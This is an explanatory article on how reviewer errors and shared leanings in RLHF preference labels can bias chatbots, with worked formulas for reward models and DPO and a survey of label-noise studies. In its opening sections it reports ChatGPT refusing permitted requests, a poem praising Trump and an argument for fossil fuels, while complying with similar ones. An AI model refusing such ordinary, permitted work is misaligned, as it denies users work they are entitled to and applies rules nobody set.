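# Whether unreliable reviewers bias models trained by RLHF, and how the bias can be removed

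## The claim about reviewers and how their ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce answers that people rate highly. The developer pays reviewers (also called labellers, annotators or raters) to compare or grade the model's answers using written guidelines, then uses their ratings to train the model. The model applies what it learns from the ratings, including the reviewers' mistakes and leanings, to conversations that no reviewer saw. When a chatbot's answers consistently favour one side, in politics for instance, one explanation is that some reviewers did not follow the guidelines closely.

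### What OpenAI said about its reviewers

In the winter after ChatGPT's release, conservatives in the United States complained that it leaned left. It had declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes", saying it did not produce partisan content, but then described Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) reported both answers, along with a tweet in which Elon Musk called the matter "a serious concern".

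OpenAI replied to the complaints about ChatGPT on 16 February 2023 in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* It conceded that many of them were valid. It also wrote that its guidelines explicitly say reviewers "should not favor any political group", and that any biases that still emerge are "bugs, not features". A reader can easily conclude that if the guidelines were neutral and the chatbot was not, someone must have broken the guidelines.

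OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. In the same post, it said that models pick up some of the biases in the text they learn from before any reviewer is involved, and it named the demographic make-up of its reviewers as another possible source. It also promised reviewers clearer instructions about the pitfalls of bias and about controversial figures and themes, which would make little sense as a remedy if reviewers had ignored instructions that were already clear. OpenAI described some of its guidance as very general, for example "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and its staff met reviewers weekly to answer questions about it.

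OpenAI released part of the guidelines with the post. The chatbot should not take sides between political parties, nor should it "judge one group as good or bad", as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *'I can't answer that'*. A more concrete rule is that if a user wants an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot should supply it "without qualifiers", according to the list in The Verge's *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules*. Right-wing outlets had criticized ChatGPT for, among other things, refusing to make that argument.

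This is a less clear case of behaviour contradicting a written rule than it seems. The guidelines are dated July 2022, but Kopytoff noted that OpenAI updated them in December, after the launch, based on what it had learned. The fossil-fuel rule mentions a user who had already asked for the argument, so OpenAI may have added it after reviewers gave the ratings that shaped the refusal, in which case they could not have broken it. The two poems raise a different difficulty, because their unfairness shows only when someone compares them. A reviewer typically judges answers to one prompt at a time and might find nothing wrong with either poem.

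Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the subject in March 2023, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether a model's bias could be separated from that of the company's employees. "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters," Altman answered, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He said that selecting these raters was the part of the process OpenAI understood least well, and that the company had not yet built a way to verify that it had a representative sample. This worry is about who the reviewers are, because even conscientious reviewers who apply every rule have to use judgement in cases the rules don't cover, and similar people tend to judge in similar ways.

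The guidelines later grew into a fuller public document, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI based the first draft partly on its earlier RLHF documentation and meant it for the researchers and reviewers who create RLHF data. The company was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly, without reviewers.

### Three claims in one

The explanation by way of careless reviewers contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

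One assumption is that the bias entered through the ratings. It might instead have come from earlier training, on internet text or on example answers that people wrote. If so, a developer could find nothing wrong with any of the ratings and still have a biased chatbot.

The claim also assumes that the biased ratings broke the guidelines. But reviewers can follow the guidelines and still pass on a bias, because the guidelines are vague or silent on the point, or ask for the wrong thing. The difference matters because closer supervision helps when reviewers disobey the guidelines, but when the guidelines are at fault, it only makes reviewers reproduce the fault more faithfully.

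The word "bugs" presupposes the remaining claim, that the bias can be removed. A developer might find the responsible ratings, correct or drop them and repeat the training, or might change the finished model directly. Whether the bias can be removed does not depend on where it came from. New ratings might suppress a bias that the model learned from internet text, and a bias that came from ratings might remain if the developer deletes those ratings but keeps working with the same model.

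OpenAI's later figures bear only on this last claim. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and set out a way to measure it. MediaPost reported that, by this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. These signs included opinions that the model presented as its own, one-sided coverage, and language that amplified the user's slant. Total bias can therefore fall, at least by the developer's own measure, but the fall does not show which stage of training the bias came from, and finding that out requires examining the stages themselves.

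### From internet text to preference pairs

The standard method goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To illustrate the method with the fossil-fuel rule, suppose a prompt asks for an argument in favour of using more fossil fuels. Answer A makes the argument, while answer B declines and lists the harms of climate change. Under the published rule, A is the better answer, whatever the reviewer thinks of fossil fuels.

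Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. This gives it grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but does not teach it to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows such a model completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifting into executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. A model at this stage might continue the fossil-fuel request with a list of other essay topics. But it has already learned which arguments about energy tend to occur together, and in what tone people make them.

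The next step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them until it responds in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. This step produces the reference model, and later training should keep the model fairly close to it. People can introduce bias at this step without rating any answers, since a contractor who writes a refusal to the fossil-fuel prompt directly trains the model to refuse.

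The ratings begin only at this stage. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a reviewer indicates which is better. The unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one the reviewer preferred. In our example, the label should favour A.

Labels are not fully independent of each other, because many come from the same ranking. To save time, the InstructGPT reviewers ranked four to nine answers at once, covering about 33,000 prompts in total. The researchers then turned each ranking into every pair it implied, which makes 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. A reviewer who mistakenly ranks the worst of nine answers first therefore creates eight wrong labels, all in favour of that answer.

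### The reward model

The language model generates too many answers in training for reviewers to grade them all, so the developer trains a reward model to grade them instead. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score instead of text.

To get from labels to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. The probability that a reviewer prefers A to B is then

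$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

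Training adjusts the scores until they make the observed labels as probable as possible. Formally it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the label marks as preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs. If 88 in 100 labels on the fossil-fuel pair favour A, the best fit for that pair is a lead of about 2 for A. If 88 in 100 favour B, the best fit is the same lead for B. Nothing in the formula refers to the guidelines. They affect the reward model only so far as they affected the labels.

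One score per answer is also a crude summary of what people want. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. When half the reviewers strongly favour answer A and the other half strongly favour answer B, the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score, as it would if every reviewer were indifferent.

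### Optimisation, and how far the model may move

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. An error on one topic can spread to others at this step. If the reward model has learned to score B above A on fossil fuels, it may well score a refusal higher on nuclear power or gun ownership too, and no reviewer checks those scores.

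The developer does not let the model chase the score without limit, because the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it trained on. The objective therefore includes a charge for departing from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the model under training gives. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small $\beta$ allows larger departures from the reference model and makes the optimisation stronger.

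The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took over from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal fine-tuned model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. This multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by $\exp\big((r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta\big)$. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the odds of A rise about sevenfold when $\beta = 1$ and about 55-fold when $\beta = 0.5$. If bad labels give B the same lead instead, the odds of B rise by the same factor.

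The formula also keeps the reference model as the starting point, so any slant it had from pre-training or from the written examples remains, and the scores only reweight it. Consistent with this, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3, the model it started from, on two standard tests of social bias, although its outputs were less toxic when the prompt asked for respectful language. Some bias evidently came before the reviewers' ratings, which did not remove it. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that the procedure aligns a model with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their reviewers and researchers.

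These steps can be repeated. Reviewers compare answers from the newer model, and their labels train a new reward model, which is then used to train the next model. For InstructGPT, though, most comparisons used answers from models that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reaches for the same solution directly. They turned the formula for the ideal model around, so that it gives the score in terms of the model:

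$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the language model, the reference model and the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

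This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is still implicit in the comparison with the reference model.

DPO trains the model directly on reviewers' labels, so there is no separate reward model to inspect for bias, although one can still compute the implied score of any answer. Training gives a pair more weight the more the implied scores contradict its label. This is sensible when the label is right, but when a reviewer mislabels an otherwise obvious pair, the mistake affects training more than a correct label on a similar pair does.

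Lambert divides current training into three stages: instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for results that can be checked, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. Preference fine-tuning deals with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and its data are noisier. Political slant and flattery fall largely under this stage, where there is no answer key for correcting the reviewers' ratings.

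### Random error and shared bias

Labels can go wrong in two ways that the formulas treat very differently. A random error is a wrong label that has nothing to do with any feature of the answers: the reviewer misread the screen, was tired, or clicked on the wrong side. Suppose such slips flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels. If attentive reviewers would prefer A with probability $P$, the labels favour A with probability

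$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,(1-P)$$

With $P$ at 88% and one label in ten flipped, A still wins 80% of the time. Its majority shrinks but survives.

The idea dates from the start of RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They built into their model a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors at a constant rate however obvious the right choice is. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the assumption amounts to $\varepsilon = 5\%$.

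A shared bias is a lean towards some attribute of answers that many reviewers have in common. An attribute can be anything that one answer has more of than another, such as length, agreement with the user, or warnings about climate change. Write $a(x,y)$ for the amount of it in an answer and $b$ for the strength of the lean. The log-odds of choosing A become

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) + b\,\big(a(x,A) - a(x,B)\big)$$

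Suppose the attribute is a warning about climate change, which B has and A lacks, and A should lead by 2. If reviewers lean toward the warning with strength 1.5, A's share of the labels falls from 88% to 62%. At strength 3 it falls to 27%, so most labels favour B even though A is better under the guidelines. Random flips cannot reverse the majority if they affect fewer than half the labels.

Researchers who simulate reviewers build in both random errors and shared biases. The simulated reviewers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, flip labels with a fixed probability. They can also be short-sighted, giving more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. If all of them are short-sighted, they share a bias towards clips that end well.

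A team of reviewers can acquire a shared bias through the way a developer recruits them. Ouyang and colleagues selected their contractors with a screening test, partly for skill at spotting harmful outputs. It was reasonable to want that skill, but the whole team would then also share any other trait that helps people pass such a test, perhaps a readiness to see harm in borderline requests. A bias in only one of 40 reviewers matters less. If the work is evenly spread, it affects 2.5% of the labels, though a single reviewer may have supplied most of the labels on a rare topic.

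Whether reviewers followed the guidelines does not determine whether their ratings contain random error or a shared bias. The reviewer who clicks on B by accident breaks the fossil-fuel rule through random error, and a team that keeps choosing B because it dislikes the argument breaks it through a shared bias. But reviewers who all favour longer answers, under guidelines that never mention length, share a bias without breaking any rule. This makes the original explanation, that reviewers "did not follow the guidelines closely", hard to interpret. It sounds like inattention, which suggests random error, and random error has no political direction. A consistent tilt needs something that many reviewers share. Inattention could still produce one if hurried reviewers all use the same shortcut, such as choosing whichever answer looks more thorough.

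## How often reviewers depart from the guidelines, and in what ways

To measure how often reviewers depart from the guidelines, someone who knows the guidelines would have to recheck a sample of ratings and mark the ones that break them. Developers may do this internally, but they rarely publish the results. The public figures come from easier checks of how often reviewers agree with each other or with researchers, or how often labels match a program's predictions. People often quote these figures as the share of "wrong" or "noisy" labels, although each uses a different definition of wrong.

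### Agreement between reviewers

The reviewers who supplied InstructGPT's training labels agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. A second group from the same vendors, which supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had to pass the screening test, so the test did not obviously raise agreement. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, although they presumably understood their own instructions.

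None of these figures involves a standard for the right answer. Suppose that every pair does have a right answer, and that each reviewer independently misses it with probability $\varepsilon$. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% then corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 16%. This is well below the 27.4% disagreement rate because a mistake by either reviewer alone causes a disagreement. But the same formula also applies to reviewers who make no mistakes. If careful reviewers split 84 to 16 on every pair because they want different things from an answer, they also agree about 73% of the time.

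Agreement rates also miss shared bias completely. A team whose members all picked the longer answer every time would score 100%.

Agreement between human reviewers was slightly higher in the more recent *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data. It approached 80% on 300 random samples, even though reviewers could also declare a tie. The prompts were different, so this does not show that reviewers have become more reliable.

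### Reviewers against researchers and experts

Comparing reviewers with better-informed people comes closer to measuring their error rate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a comparison for Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. The company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. If the researchers were always right, about 37% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. If both groups made independent mistakes equally often, the formula above puts each group's error rate at about 25%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

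Even the 37% would not measure how often crowdworkers broke guidelines, because they had few to follow. Bai and colleagues largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and chose which workers to keep mainly by the quality of their writing, not their labelling.

Bai and colleagues gave reviewers one clear instruction, that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. Reviewers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which Bai and colleagues considered one of the easiest lies to expose. This is a rare documented case of reviewers departing from an explicit instruction, and the departures all favoured the same kind of answer. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, however, so the reviewers were hardly defying them.

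Another common figure is that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences are noisy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives this figure and defines noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. It credits the figure to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), but the original numbers do not seem to fit that description.

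Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people to compare chatbots' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. Pairs of these judges agreed 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when they did not. The corresponding disagreement rates, 37% and 19%, match the ends of the range, so the range seems to describe disagreement among experts, not crowdworkers. Gao and colleagues also list a noise rate of 15–34% for AI judges on MT-Bench, which matches how often GPT-4 disagreed with those same human votes. Gao and colleagues therefore seem to treat the human votes as noisy labels in one line of the comparison and as the ground truth in the next.

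### An estimate by software

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the highest recent estimate for Helpful-Harmless in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab on five datasets. Cleanlab is an open-source program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
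| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| Helpful-Harmless | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

"Wrong" here means only that the program flagged the label, and Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples as potentially noisy. The reviewer may have made a mistake, or the program may have failed to learn what reviewers were responding to. The second explanation is hard to rule out for SHP, where the program flagged nearly half of the labels.

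Pan and colleagues seem to have marked each Helpful-Harmless answer as good or bad by itself. They trained on single answers instead of pairs, and their 321,600 samples are about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues counted. An answer that lost to a better one can still be perfectly good, so a program that checks it alone may flag its "bad" label. So although the 39% figure is close to the 37% disagreement that Anthropic found on the same data, the two do not confirm each other.

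### The same reviewer, asked again

Different people can legitimately want different answers, but comparing each reviewer's scores only with their own avoids this problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this with two datasets in which people give scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same reviewer scored near-identical exchanges at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, the rate was 36%, but this includes pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other. When both prompts meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One reviewer gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

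By the researchers' own classification of 44 PRISM cases in which a reviewer gave the same exchange different scores, carelessness was not the main explanation. In 25 cases, there was little to have a preference about. One reviewer scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the score seemed to depend on which consideration came to mind. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Only four cases looked like confusion about the task or a failure to read. These categories can be hard to tell apart, since someone who scores a greeting at both 10 and 100 may simply not be trying. However, Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among reviewers who passed attention checks.

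The most important result for bias is that, in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the reviewers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent reviewers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If this holds more widely, unreliable reviewers can bias a dataset even if they share no opinion. But part of the effect may come from the scale, because a reviewer who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and ideological traits did little to explain which reviewers were inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen them out when hiring.

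### Haste and fatigue

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for poor ratings, and expect unmonitored reviewers to save effort by answering at random. In their model, a reviewer either judges a pair of responses carefully or picks one at random, with equal probability. They assumed that hurried reviewers make random errors, and did not observe this directly.

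The broken web addresses show how the assumption can fail. Leaving links unchecked also saves effort, and it consistently favours answers that have them. Judging by length likewise saves effort and favours longer answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that longer answers tend to look more helpful and lists this as a common source of error in preference data. It is unclear how often hasty reviewers choose blindly and how often they take shared shortcuts like these.

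### Misreading the guidelines

Reviewers can interpret short instructions differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one reviewer may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each could apply their own interpretation faithfully and pass any test of consistency. Differing interpretations partly offset each other across the team, but if the wording leads most reviewers to the same unintended one, the result is a shared bias. The evidence for this comes mostly from survey research, where the same question often works differently in different groups. A developer would have to interview reviewers or compare groups of them to detect such a bias in preference data.

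Reviewers may also simply mix up their instructions. For the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, they had to choose the *more* harmful answer, in an interface very similar to the one where they chose the more helpful answer. Bai and colleagues do not report that anyone confused the two, but a reviewer who did would reverse the label. Occasional mistakes of this kind would be random error.

### Personal conviction and lack of expertise

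Even highly qualified reviewers can disagree because of their convictions, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages, using detailed written scales for eight qualities. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

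The psychiatrists still disagreed badly. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for individual qualities, and values below 0.40 count as poor. They disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm, where one might expect the safety rules to be clearest, than about answers on attention disorders.

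Reliability was lowest for ratings of whether the chatbot made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high grade required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not present its answer as therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible, so it is hard to say that either psychiatrist broke the guidelines.

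The study had only three people, so it shows that conviction can have this effect but not how common it is. Their convictions also conflicted, so averaging them produced a compromise that none of the three held. A shared bias would require most of a team to hold the same conviction.

Reviewers without the relevant knowledge cannot tell which answer is correct. If they guess, they add random error. More likely, they judge by how an answer sounds, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors. Since all reviewers can recognize fluency, this should bias them in the same direction.

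Anthropic's reward model, which was trained on crowdworkers' labels, had such a bias. It scored a confident account of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. But people wrote both answers for a test, so the answers may have been too different from the training data for the scores to mean much. Hiring experts should help with factual errors, but the psychiatrists' results suggest that it will not settle questions of judgement.

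### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

A reviewer can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. There seem to be no public figures on how often reviewers of preference data do this. The nearest evidence is that people are fairly willing to defer to such verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed human judges GPT-4's opinion in cases where they had disagreed with it, the judges found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

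Reviewers who copied a chatbot would mostly introduce shared bias, because many of them would inherit the same habits. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may have different weaknesses, but reviewers who copied a better model would still share its mistakes. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, considerably more often than people did, so any mistakes they make are likely to be the same ones.

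Favouring whichever answer comes first would do less damage. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on very similar answers only 65% of the time when they swapped the order, and that it usually favoured the first. If the interface shuffles the answers, this preference is unrelated to their content and amounts to random error.

### The hypothesis about stressful work

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift many reviewers' judgements in the same direction. They suggest that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, and are slow to move on to advice. Reviewers who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same disturbing material might shift together. The strain could carry over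 from other work, such as moderating violent content, or arise in preference labelling itself when prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that reviewers under strain may favor validating answers, and they include a plan for an audit. They have no measurements of stressed reviewers and do not claim that any particular model was affected. To illustrate why such a shift would matter, they suppose that 20% of labels come from reviewers under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer would then rise by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

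The evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reporting that describes repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, precarious contracts and little mental-health support. Much less is public about people who rank chatbot answers. Some of them plausibly work under similar conditions, since the same vendors may employ both groups, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that public sources do not show how much the groups overlap.

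Their audit would give models 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure how early and how strongly the answers validate the user. They predict that the pattern will be strong on prompts about distress and weak on neutral ones. Finding it would not establish the cause, because a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose. The planned pilot would reveal even less about reviewers, because it would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model for which GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated answer pairs. The pilot is meant to check the measuring instruments.

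A direct test would follow individual reviewers to see whether their preference for answers that validate the user grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. If their labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Only developers and their vendors have the records needed for this test.

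### What outsiders cannot check

To measure departures from the guidelines directly, researchers would need the guidelines in force at the time, the individual ratings, and a way to tell which reviewer gave each rating. Developers seldom publish all three. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found most major RLHF papers omit even the rate of agreement between reviewers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public datasets usually lack any record of workload, breaks, earlier assignments or what a reviewer had recently read, so outsiders cannot easily separate the effects of fatigue from differences of opinion.

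Some newer datasets include more information about who gave which rating. HelpSteer2 first came with only the average score of five reviewers, and its makers later added the individual scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). MultiPref identifies each of the 227 people who labelled its training data. *RE-PO* (2025) used those identities to estimate how reliable each person was. It found that most were reliable, but gave less weight to the labels of a sizeable minority. The method estimates reliability from patterns in the labels and doesn't check them against guidelines, so it could also give less weight to a careful reviewer who applied a rule that most colleagues ignored.

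Companies probably have better figures on how often reviewers break the guidelines. Liu and colleagues describe checks by experts as the industry's usual form of quality control, so developers and vendors are likely to know how many ratings those experts rejected and which reviewers gave them.

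## What the reward model learns from random errors and from shared bias

A reward model learns from many labels at once, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other, while errors in the same direction add up. A developer therefore can't use the error rate alone, even an accurate one, to judge how much damage the errors do.

### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose attentive reviewers would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and slips flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Rearranging the earlier formula for A's share of the labels gives

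$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

$$\text{observed share} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Random errors at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the distance between A's share of the labels and one half by $1-2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this factor is positive and the better answer keeps its majority. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the worse answer gets the majority.

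If $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A's share of the labels falls from 0.8 to 0.68, and its lead over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 18. Chance variation in the share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure of the smaller lead, or 2.8 times as many here. The labels can be spread over similar pairs, because a reward model learns from those too. The multiplier is 1.6 when 10% of labels flip, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. If random errors caused all the disagreement among InstructGPT's reviewers, $\varepsilon$ would be about 16% and the multiplier would be 2.2.

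*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a similar result for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. The upper bound on the trained model's error grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping the bound constant as $\varepsilon$ rises takes the same increase in data. The proof covers only a simplified class of models.

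More data restores confidence in the order of the answers, but not the size of the gap between their scores. In the example, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75, and ordinary training converges on the smaller gap. Larger gaps also shrink by a greater proportion. With 20% of labels flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so no gap can exceed 1.39. A preference that 99% of attentive reviewers share should produce a gap of 4.6, but produces a gap of 1.35.

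*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only a correct ranking. It also proves that, if reviewers' labels agree with the true scores often enough, a reward model that predicts the labels' order well will probably recover the true order too. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so compressed scores move the language model less at the same $\beta$.

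All of this assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, but Pan and colleagues argue that errors depend on the example, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. So even if 20% of labels are wrong on average, most labels can be wrong on some prompts. The reward model learns the wrong ranking on those prompts, and more labels of the same kind reinforce the error.

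### A shared lean becomes part of the score

Now suppose that reviewers make no slips but share a lean of strength $\theta$ towards an attribute (the first section called this strength $b$). If B has the attribute and A lacks it, the lean lowers the log-odds of choosing A by $\theta$. Unbiased reviewers would give the same labels if B really deserved a score $\theta$ points higher. The scores that fit the labels best are therefore

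$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \theta\,a(x,y)$$

where $a(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it does not. These scores fit the biased labels as well as the true scores would fit unbiased ones, so the training loss gives no sign of a problem.

With $\theta = 1$, reviewers pick the answer with the attribute in 73% of otherwise equal pairs. A developer would estimate from 100 such pairs that the attribute is worth 1 point, with a standard error of 0.23. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate would still be 1, but the standard error would fall to 0.02. The attribute's true worth in this example is 0, so the extra data doesn't reduce the 1-point error.

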